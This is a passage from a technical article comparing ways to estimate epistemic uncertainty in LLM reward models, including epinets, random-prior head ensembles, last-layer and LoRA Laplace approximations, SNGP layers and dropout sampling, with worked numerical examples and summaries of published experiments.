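Here r₀ is the ordinary reward, z is the embedding, h is the epinet, and sg means "stop gradient". The epistemic index ξ is a short list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each draw of ξ gives one complete reward function, like picking one member of an ensemble. Where the reward barely changes between draws, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low.

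Since r₀ and z don't depend on ξ, the backbone runs only once, however many draws of ξ the developer chooses at scoring time. Osband and colleagues used 1,000 draws on ImageNet, and the epinet still took less than half of the total computation.

The trainable part of h is an MLP that takes the embedding and ξ as input and outputs a vector v with as many entries as ξ. The epinet's output is the dot product v · ξ. If v did not depend on ξ, the reward would follow a normal distribution around r₀, with a standard deviation equal to the length of v. For two responses with vectors v and v′, the standard deviation of the score difference would be the length of v − v′.

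This holds only if both responses get the same draw of ξ. Suppose v is (3, 4) for one response and (3, 3.5) for the other. The rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 4.6, but most of that variation is shared, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.5. With a separate draw of ξ for each response, it would be 6.8.

During training, the stop-gradient treats the embedding as a constant when computing the gradient of h, so the epinet's weights adapt to the embedding while the backbone learns only through r₀. Osband and colleagues found that this more reliably produced models that did well on new data, likely because the backbone could otherwise reduce the loss by changing the embedding until h hardly varied. The stop-gradient also saves compute, because the backward pass for each draw ends at the embedding. It has no effect when the backbone is frozen, as in the ImageNet tests.

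The index can also be discrete. If it is an integer k drawn uniformly from 1 to K, and r(x, y, k) is the reward from member k, the result is an ordinary ensemble, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) shows. The epinet formula also covers head ensembles. Let ξ be a list of K numbers with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and let v depend only on the embedding. Then v · ξ is the k-th entry of v, and each entry is a head. If ξ is Gaussian instead, v · ξ is a weighted sum of the K heads, with infinitely many possible weightings.

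### Fixed random priors

Training pushes the reward towards the same answer for every ξ, since every draw has to fit the same comparisons. An epinet that starts with outputs near zero could easily stay near zero everywhere, including on responses unlike anything in the data. Osband and colleagues therefore split it in two:

h(z, ξ) = g(z, ξ) + f(z, ξ)

The network g is trainable. The network f, called the prior network, has random weights that never change.

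The idea comes from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave each ensemble member its own fixed random function and trained the rest of the member so that the sum of the two fitted the data. The table illustrates this for two heads with invented numbers.

| Pair of responses | Head | Fixed part | Trained part | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
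| Like the training data | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Like the training data | 2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlike the training data | 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Unlike the training data | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

After training, both heads cancel their fixed random functions on the familiar pair and output a difference of 1. They weren't trained to do this on the unfamiliar pair, so the random functions still affect their outputs there. How far the cancellation extends beyond the training data depends on how g generalizes.

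If the fixed part, or prior, is too small, the heads agree about everything, and if it is too large, training can't fully cancel it. Osband and colleagues found that ImageNet performance fell quickly once the priors were too large. The right size depends on the data, so a builder has to tune it on held-out comparisons.

For linear heads, adding a fixed prior is equivalent to penalizing each head's distance from its random starting weights, as *RewardUQ* does. If a head's weights are the sum of a fixed part and a trained part, penalizing the size of the trained part is the same as penalizing the distance from the fixed part. For MLPs the two methods differ. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer compared them on exploration problems in which almost every sequence of actions earns no reward. Only ensembles with added prior networks could solve the large problems, and tuning the strength of the penalty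 made little difference. They suggest that penalizing a large network's weights in this way does little to constrain its outputs. The experiments used small networks learning to act, so the result favors prior networks for reward heads but is not conclusive.

They also prove that, for linear regression with Gaussian noise, the members are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that the prior and the data together imply. Osband and colleagues extend this to linear epinets as the index gets longer. Both proofs require each member to train on labels with its own random noise added. For example, if a single weight has a prior variance of 1 and is measured nine times with a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is the sum of the nine measurements and the prior guess, divided by ten, and the posterior variance is 0.1. If the members have different prior guesses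 but identical labels, they differ only in the guess, which is divided by ten, so the variance across members is 0.01. Adding fresh noise to all nine labels for each member raises it to 0.1, matching the posterior variance.

With random priors but no label noise, the spread between heads therefore shrinks in the right places but too fast. This affects confidence intervals more than rankings of outputs by uncertainty. The practical way to add label noise to preference comparisons is to bootstrap them, which Osband and colleagues recommend when labels are noisy and the noise varies between inputs, as it does here. Bootstrapping leaves each head with fewer labels, but this matters less if a separate head trained on all the data supplies the score and the bootstrapped heads supply only the spread.

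### Testing with joint predictions

Osband and colleagues judge an epinet by its joint predictions, meaning the probabilities it gives to several labels at once. Their example is a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A classifier's joint prediction for two labels of the same drawing shows whether its probability of 0.5 comes from disagreement among people or from its own ignorance. If people disagree, the second label still has a probability of 0.5 once the first is known, whereas if the classifier is ignorant, the first label determines the second.

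The same test works for preferences. If two raters judge the same pair independently, the ensemble's estimate of the chance that both choose the first response is the average of p² over its models. This is 0.25 for five models that all give 0.5, and 0.33 for five that give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of p, which is the epistemic part in the earlier table. Scoring joint predictions therefore partly tests the epistemic estimate, and it requires only ordinary labels.

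On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, with fewer weights than two of them. The epinet had only 50 hidden units and an index of 30 numbers. It hardly changed accuracy on single labels, so adding an epinet is not a way to get better scores. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) tested the ImageNet epinet on shifted images and again found far better joint predictions than the ensembles made, with little more computation than the base network needs.

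Photographs are an easy case, though, because identical images almost always get the same label. Nearly all the uncertainty about them is epistemic, so a method that counted all uncertainty as epistemic would do well. The same method would fail on preferences, where much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between raters.

### Ten heads on Gemini Nano

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) modelled preferences with a plain head ensemble on a frozen backbone, the small Google language model Gemini Nano. Ten MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, read the backbone's last-layer embedding. The index, a whole number from 1 to 10, selected one of these heads. The ensemble had no prior networks. A penalty pulled each head towards its starting weights and weakened in proportion to the number of labels collected, so the random start mattered less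 over time.

The raters were simulated. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro gave each pair a preference probability p, and the simulator sampled a choice with that probability. Two draws for the same pair matched 62% of the time on average. The average of p(1 − p) was therefore 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25, which makes this a much noisier problem than ImageNet.

After 40,000 labels, the ten heads predicted single choices about as well as one head of the same design, but their joint predictions were much better. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this a sanity check, which seems right because a single head has no epistemic spread and is therefore a weak baseline. The result shows that the spread carries some information, but not how much of the error it accounts for.

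A variance estimated from only ten heads is also noisy, with a relative standard error of 47% by the formula given earlier. In one of their selection rules, Dwaracherla and colleagues estimated the variance from 30 random draws of the index, which can only be noisier than using each of the ten heads once.

### Two hundred networks on Gemma

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a much larger design, on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. It has three kinds of head, all of them MLPs with two hidden layers:

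- one point-estimate head, 1,024 units wide, which supplies the score
- 100 prior networks, 256 units wide, with fixed random weights
- 100 trained networks, 1,024 units wide, each paired with one prior network

The index k runs from 0 to 100. At k = 0, the reward comes from the point-estimate head. At any other k, the model adds the outputs of the k-th prior network and the k-th trained network. Asghari and colleagues call the trained networks "differential", which suggests that the sum may also include the point estimate. The spread of the score differences would be the same either way, because the point estimate doesn't vary with k. With 100 members, the relative standard error of the variance falls to 14%.

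After each batch of 64 comparisons, an ordinary update adjusts the point-estimate head and the backbone. The backbone then stays fixed while each of the 100 trained networks takes a step on the same loss. This stop-gradient prevents the spread from distorting the score. But the backbone still changes between batches, so the prior networks' outputs drift even though their weights are fixed, and the trained networks must keep adjusting to the drift. Asghari and colleagues describe no bootstrap or other label noise. If there was none, the networks differ only because of their random weights, and by the calculation above the spread should be too small where labels are plentiful.

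Replacing the linear head with an MLP did not improve the algorithms that did not use uncertainty, so any benefit of the design comes from the spread in predictions. Both papers report needing far fewer labels, but the reduction depends on the acquisition rule as well as the heads.

### How many weights the heads add

Asghari and colleagues put the increase in parameters at "well under 5%", but the widths they state give a somewhat larger figure. They cite the technical report for *Gemma 2* (2024), whose nine-billion-parameter model has an embedding of 3,584 numbers and 9.24 billion weights in total. If every head reads the whole embedding, a head 1,024 units wide has 3,584 × 1,024 weights in its first layer and 1,024 × 1,024 in its second. The output layer and biases bring the head's total to 4.72 million parameters.

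| Part | Weights in each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate head | 4.72 million | 1 | 4.7 million |
| Prior networks | 0.98 million | 100 | 98.4 million |
| Trained networks | 4.72 million | 100 | 472.2 million |
| All heads | | | 575.3 million |

The total is 6.2% of the model, or 5.2% without the prior networks, which are never trained. The total would fall below 5% only if the embedding were narrower than about 2,700 numbers. Perhaps the heads take a compressed embedding as input, or one of the stated widths is wrong. For example, if the trained networks were also 256 units wide, the total would be 2.2%.

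The discrepancy has little effect on speed because the heads run once per response, while the backbone runs on every token. For a response of 500 tokens, the heads add roughly 0.01% to the computation. They do take up memory, but narrower heads can save most of it. On the same embedding, ten heads of the size Dwaracherla and colleagues used would have 4.8 million weights in total, about as many as a single trained network in the larger design.

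### Distinctions missing from the embedding

Every head computes its reward from the embedding alone. If two responses have the same embedding, every head gives them the same reward. All the score differences are then 0, and so is their spread, even if one response is right and the other wrong. Embeddings that are merely close have nearly the same effect. For linear heads the variance of the score difference is

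Δzᵀ C Δz

where Δz is the difference between the embeddings and C the covariance of the weights across heads. Halving the distance between the embeddings cuts the variance to a quarter. Adding heads, widening them or enlarging the priors cannot recover a distinction that is absent from their input.

Two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one sign might be such a case. A general language model uses its last-layer embedding to predict the next word, and a sign error many lines earlier may have little effect on that prediction.

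The same property helps when two responses are equivalent. Asghari and colleagues show how much their heads disagreed about pairs drawn from sixteen responses to a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." They chose simple and extreme examples, but the heads had not yet been trained on preferences, so their disagreement could only reflect how far apart the embeddings were. The disagreement is useful to the extent that the embedding separates responses by meaning and quality.

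The usual remedy is to start from a backbone already tuned for reward modeling. A linear head can give two responses different rewards only if their embeddings differ, so tuning on comparisons pushes apart the embeddings of responses that raters judge differently. *RewardUQ* found that head ensembles benefit considerably from such a start. But the heads are still limited by what the embedding distinguishes. It separates responses by the differences that mattered in the earlier comparisons, and may fail to capture others that matter in the new ones, such as those that mark a style of wrong answer the earlier raters never saw.

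Asghari and colleagues also tune the backbone as new labels arrive, which Dwaracherla and colleagues had expected to improve performance. This tuning could restore a distinction missing from the embeddings, given the right labels. But disagreement among the heads helps determine which pairs get labeled, and the heads show no disagreement about a pair whose embeddings coincide, so the labels needed to restore the distinction arrive only by chance. A developer can guard against this by also sending some randomly chosen pairs to raters.

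Another option is to give the heads more inputs. An epinet can by definition use any of the base network's hidden units, and on ImageNet some of the prior networks take the raw image as input. A reward head could similarly use embeddings from earlier layers, which the backbone computes anyway. Neither reward-model design does this, though Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. The trained networks would need the same extra inputs as the priors. Otherwise they could not cancel the priors on familiar responses, and the spread would stay high no matter how many labels the developer bought.

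## One trained model: last-layer Laplace approximations and dropout sampling

Linear heads trained to convergence on a frozen backbone all reach the same weights, so an ensemble of them has no spread. However, the more steeply the loss rises around those weights, the more precisely the comparisons determine them. If the loss is nearly flat, many other values would have fitted about as well. A last-layer Laplace approximation uses this curvature to estimate uncertainty, and it can be applied to an existing reward model. Dropout sampling also needs only one model, but its spread comes from switching off random units, which has a much weaker connection to how much data the model has seen.

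### Deriving the last-layer estimate

Let d be the difference between the embeddings of two responses, written Δz earlier. The score difference is then w · d. The derivation assumes a fixed backbone and covers only uncertainty in the head's weights w.

1. Choose a prior. Before seeing any comparisons, assume that each weight follows a normal distribution around 0 with variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision.

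2. Write down the loss that combines the prior with the data, where dᵢ is the embedding difference in comparison i, chosen response minus rejected:

   L(w) = Σᵢ −log σ(w · dᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

   This is the usual preference loss plus a penalty on large weights. Call the weights that minimize it ŵ.

3. Differentiate twice to get the matrix of curvatures, the Hessian. The second derivative of −log σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so with pᵢ as the preference probability for comparison i,

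   H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

4. Replace the loss with a parabola that has the same minimum and curvature, L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). A loss of this shape corresponds to a normal distribution over w with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.

5. Apply this to a new pair. Its score difference w · d is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean ŵ · d and standard deviation

   u = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

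This is the formula for the spread of linear heads, with H⁻¹ in place of the covariance measured across heads. Each term in the sum for H is the information that one comparison adds about the weights, so u is small for a pair whose two responses differ in the same ways as those in many training pairs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the estimate to a trained reward model whose head has about 512 weights, without changing how the model trains.

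The loss in step 2 is a sum over the n comparisons, but training code usually averages over them. A penalty of strength λ′ on the averaged loss corresponds to a prior precision of λ = nλ′, so with 60,000 comparisons and a strength of 0.01, λ is 600. *RewardUQ* writes the training loss as an average and H as a sum but uses the same λ in both, so anyone copying the formulas needs to rescale λ in one of them.

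### Two pairs with the same preference probability

Suppose the embedding has two entries and the training data are 100 pairs whose embeddings all differ by (1, 0). Raters preferred the first response in 73 of them. The prior precision is 1 and the trained head weights are (1, 1). Assume the developer started from an older reward model with weights (1, 1) and centered the prior there. A prior centered on 0 would have left the second weight at 0, since none of the comparisons depend on it. The prior's center affects ŵ but not the formula for H.

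Every training pair has a score difference of 1 and a preference probability of 0.73, so each one gets a weight of 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197, in H. The first diagonal entry of H is 1 + 100 × 0.197 = 20.7, the second is 1, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.

| Embedding difference of new pair | Score difference | Preference probability | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 2/√20.7 = 0.44 |
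| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | 2/√1 = 2.0 |

The reward model's own output is the same for both pairs, but the first score difference is 4.5 standard deviations from 0 and the second is only one. Under the normal approximation, the second difference has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign. The first uncertainty would be 0.39 instead of 0.44 if every training pair had the largest possible weight, 0.25, which occurs at a score difference of 0.

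The figure of 2.0 comes entirely from the prior. In a direction that no training comparison covers, u is the length of d divided by √λ. With a prior precision λ of 100, the uncertainties would be 0.18 and 0.20, and the estimate would hardly distinguish the pairs. With a λ of 0.01, they would be 0.45 and 20. No training comparison covers the second direction, so a developer needs held-out comparisons of an unfamiliar kind to tune λ.

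The estimate should use the difference between the two responses' embeddings, not the embedding of one response. Suppose the first new pair has embeddings (3, 5) and (1, 5). Putting each into the formula separately gives uncertainties of 5.04 and 5.00. Almost all of this comes from the shared second entry, which cancels when we subtract, so the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.44. *RewardUQ* computes u for each response and adds the two to get the widest interval for the pair, which here would give about 10. This is again the problem of the arbitrary reward level.

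H depends on the outcome of each comparison only through the probabilities pᵢ, so the estimate, like an ensemble, misses any errors in the labels.

A backbone trained for too many epochs may give the chosen response a probability of 0.99 in most training pairs, so the weight p(1 − p) is about 0.01, a twentieth of the weight in the example. This shrinks H and raises u, even for the kinds of pairs the model has seen most often. Stopping training early helps, and so does removing the weights from H, which some developers do for another reason.

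### Updating H as labels arrive

The weights p(1 − p) depend on ŵ, which changes with every new label, so computing H exactly requires another pass over all earlier comparisons. *RewardUQ* omits the weights to avoid this, and credits the idea to Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Their theoretical analysis keeps the weights, so the simplification presumably comes from the faster batch version used in their experiments.

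Without weights, a new comparison simply adds ddᵀ to H, and the inverse follows from a standard identity:

H⁻¹ ← H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹d)(H⁻¹d)ᵀ / (1 + dᵀH⁻¹d)

The label doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer can calculate how much a comparison would reduce the uncertainty about every other pair before asking a rater to make it.

The weights fall from 0.25 at a score difference of 0 to 0.045 at a difference of 3, so omitting them can change the ranking. If every weight had the same value c, H would equal c(Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ + (λ/c)I), and the unweighted version would give the same ranking with a different prior precision. Omitting the weights also treats every label as at least four times as informative as it is. In the example, one label on the pair (0, 2) would lower its uncertainty from 2.0 to 0.89 without weights, but only to 1.68 with its proper weight of 0.105.

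Another option is to fix each comparison's weight when its label arrives. Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, do something similar by adding each new batch's Hessian to the total from earlier batches. They also keep training the backbone, so the older terms describe embeddings that the model no longer produces. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, treat the whole problem as tracking a distribution over the network's parameters as labels come in. They report better calibration and shorter run times than other Bayesian methods, but on control tasks rather than language.

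Das and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust u. If the true reward is exactly linear in a fixed embedding, then with high probability the error in any score difference is at most u times a factor that is the same for all pairs. They use this to show that always labeling the pair with the largest u shrinks the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

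Random selection has no such guarantee. The proof uses a setting much like the example above. All prompts but one have an embedding difference of (1, 0), and the remaining prompt has (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are a multiple of (0.5, 0.87), so the first response is better for every prompt. A learner that picks prompts at random probably never draws the odd one. It then learns weights along (1, 0) and prefers the wrong response for that prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 100 labels, the proof shows that this happens with probability at least 80%. Only one prompt in a thousand is affected, so average performance would barely change, and the result matters most where a rare failure does serious harm.

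Das and colleagues found clear improvements over random selection in both the reward model and the final policy, in experiments with GPT-2 on movie reviews and the two-billion-parameter Gemma on dialogue. Both models are small, and neither experiment compares the Laplace estimate with an ensemble. *ActiveDPO* (2025) objects that the uncertainty estimate comes from a model separate from the language model being trained, while different language models need different preference data. The objection is fair if the aim is to train one particular policy, but weaker if the developer wants to know which of the reward model's own scores to check.

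### Counting responses instead of comparisons

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a similar formula as part of a training method called AdvPO. With z as the embedding of one response, it is

U(x, y) = b √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M = λI + Σ zzᵀ

The sum runs over every response in the training data, chosen or rejected, and b is a constant. M is the same size as H from the Laplace approximation, but it sums single embeddings and has no p(1 − p) weights. A developer computes its inverse once. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network. The error bound also contains another constant, which is left out because it is the same for all responses.

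Adding up single embeddings can reverse the ranking. Suppose the 100 training pairs in the example all had embeddings (1, 3) and (0, 3). Their differences are still (1, 0), so H doesn't change. But every response has a large second entry, so that direction looks well explored in M, even though no comparison tested it. Using M with b = 1, we get an uncertainty of 0.28 for the new difference (2, 0) and 0.07 for (0, 2). The pair about which the labels contain no information therefore looks safer. Changing b can't correct this because it multiplies both figures.

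U is best read as a measure of how unusual a response is, whether or not comparisons bear on what makes it unusual. This can still be useful, because over-optimized policies produce unusual outputs. Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels from a 13-billion-parameter "gold" model, 30% of them deliberately wrong. They trained a policy against the smaller model for 1,500 steps, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, and recorded outputs every ten steps. U rose with the gap between the two models' scores on dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The spread in scores among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, and using five didn't help.

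A Gaussian process on the same embeddings did about as well as U on dialogue. On summaries, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when the two models' scores still agreed. As with the LoRA ensembles of Zhai and colleagues, the test doesn't show whether U identifies the worst-scored outputs at a given step.

They also compared policies trained with an uncertainty penalty subtracted from the reward of every output. GPT-4 judged the responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its judgments were inconsistent or tied.

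| Policy penalized by U, compared with | Dialogue: wins and losses (200 prompts) | Summaries: wins and losses (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with no penalty | 33.5% and 27.0% | 50% and 30% |
| Policy penalized by the 3-billion ensemble | 39.5% and 31.0% | 64% and 26% |

The dialogue results, such as the 67 wins against 54 losses in the upper row, are within the range of chance. The summary results are clearer, but the lower row compares a seven-billion-parameter reward model with several smaller ones, so U's advantage may come from the better reward model. AdvPO itself instead uses M to search for the head weights least favorable to the policy's average output relative to reference responses. It beat the per-output penalty by 36.0% to 24.5% on dialogue and 67% to 30% on summaries.

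### Laplace on LoRA weights

Like a head ensemble, a last-layer estimate cannot capture uncertainty about a distinction that the embedding doesn't encode. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) extends the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, which are spread throughout the backbone.

The reward is not a linear function of the adapter's weights, so step 5 has to use a linear approximation. Near the trained weights θ̂, the reward changes by approximately J · (θ − θ̂), where J is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. The variance of a reward is then JᵀH⁻¹J. For a pair, J is the difference between the two responses' gradients. If the only weights are those of a linear head, the gradient is the embedding, and the formula reduces to the last-layer one.

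Two responses with identical embeddings can still have different gradients in the earlier layers, because their intermediate activations differ. A Laplace approximation that includes those layers then gives their score difference a positive variance. In principle this fixes the main weakness of head-only methods, which give that difference zero variance, though nobody has measured how often this matters for reward models. The method needs a backward pass for every response, and its Hessian is far too large to store in full, so the Hessian must be approximated further.

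Yang and colleagues tested the estimate on a reward model with only 70 million parameters. They used a seven-billion-parameter gold model to label its training data and score the results. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, then used the small model to select the best of n responses for increasing n. With the plain reward model, the gold-model scores of the selected responses fell once n was large enough. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation from the reward reduced this drop, and the two penalties performed about equally well. An ensemble of reward models also beat the plain model by a wide margin, and applying Laplace to each member improved it further.

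The last result suggests that the Laplace variance provides information that averaging over an ensemble doesn't. But a reward model one hundredth the size of the gold model makes many errors that a larger one would not, which leaves more room for any cautious rule to improve results. The paper also has no last-layer Laplace baseline, so it doesn't show whether the extra weights were worth the compute.

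### A Gaussian process in place of the linear head

Another weakness of the last-layer estimate is that, because the head is linear, the score difference and its uncertainty grow in proportion as a pair moves further along a given direction. A pair with embedding difference (20, 0), ten times further along the familiar direction than (2, 0), has a score difference of 20 and an uncertainty of 4.4. The score difference is still 4.5 standard deviations from 0, although the training pairs differed by only 1 in this direction and the true reward may level off or reverse. Most language models normalize their embeddings, so a tenfold increase is unlikely, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Policies that wrote summaries twice as long as before were moving beyond the range of the training data in a direction that the data did cover.

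The spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues fit it to their pairwise model, which produces a single embedding h for each pair. A fixed random layer turns h into D new features:

φ(h) = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b)

The entries of W and b are random and never change, and s² sets the scale. A linear layer with weights β then computes β · φ(h). From here the method is last-layer Laplace with φ in place of the embedding difference:

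H = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

u = √(1 + c · φᵀH⁻¹φ)

The prior precision is τ here, and c is a scaling constant.

The cosines make the inner product of two pairs' features depend on the distance between their h. When the two h are close, the features nearly match, but as the distance grows, the features become unrelated and their inner product falls towards 0. The features of a pair far from all the training data, wherever it lies, therefore point in a direction in which the training data added almost nothing to H. All feature vectors have about the same length, s, so φᵀH⁻¹φ levels off at s²/τ far from the data instead of growing without limit.

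This only works if unusual pairs also have unusual embeddings. Spectral normalization is meant to ensure this by capping how much a layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction f(x) to its input x. If f multiplies distances by at most 0.5, two inputs that start 1 apart end at least 0.5 apart, so the layer can't merge them. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since 32 such layers could shrink a distance by a factor of about four billion. Xu and colleagues normalize only the linear output layer in each transformer block, so even this bound doesn't strictly apply. For a large language model, spectral normalization is better seen as mildly discouraging merged inputs than as preventing them.

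Training updates everything except W and b. H is then computed in one more pass through the data with frozen weights. At scoring time, the model divides the raw score difference β · φ by u, which moves uncertain predictions towards a probability of 0.5. With c set to π/8, this is a standard approximation to the average preference probability over all plausible weights. In the earlier example, where both pairs had a probability of 0.88, the adjusted probability is 0.87 for the familiar pair and 0.78 for the unfamiliar one.

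Xu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the SNGP layer on 6,766 comparisons. The model with the layer was slightly less accurate on all three test sets, scoring 79.3% against 80.1% on held-out comparisons, 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench, and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench, a harder set built to expose stylistic bias. These differences are small enough to be noise from a single training run. The model with the layer was wrong more often on pairs with higher u, and u was higher on both benchmarks than on data like the training set.

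A linear head has no uncertainty about the score difference between two identical responses, but the pairwise design does not have this property. An SNGP layer takes the embedding of the whole pair as input, so an unusual prompt produces unfamiliar features and high uncertainty even when the two responses are identical and the correct difference is 0. A developer who uses u to choose which pairs to label would benefit from removing near-duplicate pairs first.

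### Dropout sampling

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to 0 at each training step, using a random mask, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one unit. It is normally off when the model is in use, but dropout sampling, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, leaves it on. The developer scores a pair of responses K times, with a different mask each time, and takes the standard deviation of the K score differences. Both responses need the same mask within each repetition, for the same reason that an epinet needs the same index for both.

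The placement of the dropout masks determines how much compute the method needs and what it measures. If the masks act only on the embedding, the backbone runs once and only the head runs K times. If they act inside the backbone, every layer above the first mask runs K times.

For masks on the embedding of a linear head, we can work out the spread exactly. Each entry is set to 0 with probability q and otherwise divided by 1 − q, which keeps the average unchanged. The standard deviation of the score difference is

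√( q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²dⱼ² )

With q = 0.1 and head weights (1, 1), the dropout spread is 0.67 for both (2, 0) and (0, 2), whereas the Laplace uncertainties were 0.44 and 2.0. The dropout formula contains the weights and the new pair but nothing about the training data, so for a given set of weights the spread can't depend on the number of training comparisons. With 100,000 training pairs instead of 100, the Laplace uncertainty of (2, 0) would have fallen to 0.014, while the dropout spread would still be 0.67.

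The formula measures how much the score difference depends on a few entries of the embedding. A difference of 2 has a spread of 0.67 if it comes from one entry, and 0.01 if it comes equally from 4,096 entries. A comparison that depends on a single entry may well be fragile, but it is not necessarily unlike the training data.

### Training with dropout and deeper masks

The calculation above holds the weights fixed, and defenders of the method can reply that training with dropout changes them. Averaged over random masks, the loss on a comparison is approximately the ordinary loss plus

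½ p(1 − p) · Var(score difference under the masks)

Training therefore reduces the spread on training pairs but not on pairs that differ in other ways, so the spread should be larger on unfamiliar pairs, as we want.

In the example, the effect is small. Training on the 100 pairs with q = 0.1 lowers the first weight from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the second at 1, so the spread becomes 0.60 for the familiar pair and 0.67 for the unfamiliar one. Training on 100,000 comparisons wouldn't widen this gap. The first weight would still be about 0.9, and the familiar pair's spread would still be 0.60, because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. A linear head can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and shrinking them far would make it fit the labels worse.

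The case for using dropout sampling to estimate epistemic uncertainty is stronger when the masks are deeper in the network. A network with several nonlinear layers can learn redundant ways to compute the same score, so that the score hardly depends on which units are dropped. It learns this redundancy only for inputs like those in training. On other inputs, the masked networks may give different scores, much as the members of an ensemble do. But the masked networks share all their weights, so they probably also share more of their mistakes than separately trained members.

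This argument assumes that the network has trained with dropout long enough to build the redundancy. GPT-2 was pretrained with dropout, but many newer language models were not. Fine-tuning them with dropout on a few thousand comparisons may not build enough redundancy, and applying dropout masks to a backbone that was never trained with them mostly adds noise.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, provide the main evidence for dropout in preference learning. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy π then defines a reward of its own:

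r(x, y) = γ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π_ref is the policy before training and γ is a constant. The last term cancels in a score difference. According to *RewardUQ*, the dropout layer sits directly before the layer that predicts the next token, so this is close to the last-layer case. It differs in that the final layer is a softmax over the vocabulary, which is not linear, and the reward is a sum over all the tokens of a response. If each token gets its own mask, as in standard dropout software, much of the variation cancels in the sum. For 400 equally noisy tokens, the standard deviation of the sum is 20 times that of one token if the noise is independent, and could be up to 400 times if the whole response shares one mask.

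Mehta and colleagues used the dropout estimate to choose which comparisons to label. They tested GPT-2, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on four datasets, one of which uses quiz questions to measure how often a model makes up facts. With a limited number of labels, their method outperformed the baselines by 13% or more in the best cases and was better at avoiding invented answers. They chose dropout because memory was limited, and they avoided a separate reward model because they wanted the uncertainty of the model that makes the decisions.

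The gain comes from the selection rule and the dropout estimate together, so it is little evidence of how well dropout works alone. The rule favors prompts where the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the best response are far apart, and it could use any other uncertainty estimate. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover dropout, because the proof relies on kernel regression, whose uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate. Dropout is still a standard baseline. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its method with both dropout and a Bayesian last layer.

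### Laplace, dropout and epinets on the same task

Felicioni and colleagues compared all three methods on a content-moderation problem. At each of 100 steps, a model based on GPT-2 reads 32 comments and decides whether to publish each one. The reward is 1 for publishing a harmless comment, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for withholding any comment. Publishing therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance of toxicity is below one third.

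The model receives only the reward for the action it takes, so withholding a comment gives no information about whether the comment was toxic. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the higher predicted reward, can therefore keep withholding comments it should publish. The other policies use Thompson sampling, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward under one random draw of the weights, the dropout mask or the epistemic index. The experiments measure regret, the average reward lost relative to the best possible policy, over 20 runs on each of four datasets.

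| Method | Regret compared with the greedy policy |
|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Lowest of all methods on all four datasets |
| Epinet | Lower on all four, slightly behind last-layer Laplace |
| Laplace on all weights, diagonal Hessian | Lower on three, similar on movie reviews |
| Dropout | Lower on two, similar on movie reviews and offensive tweets |

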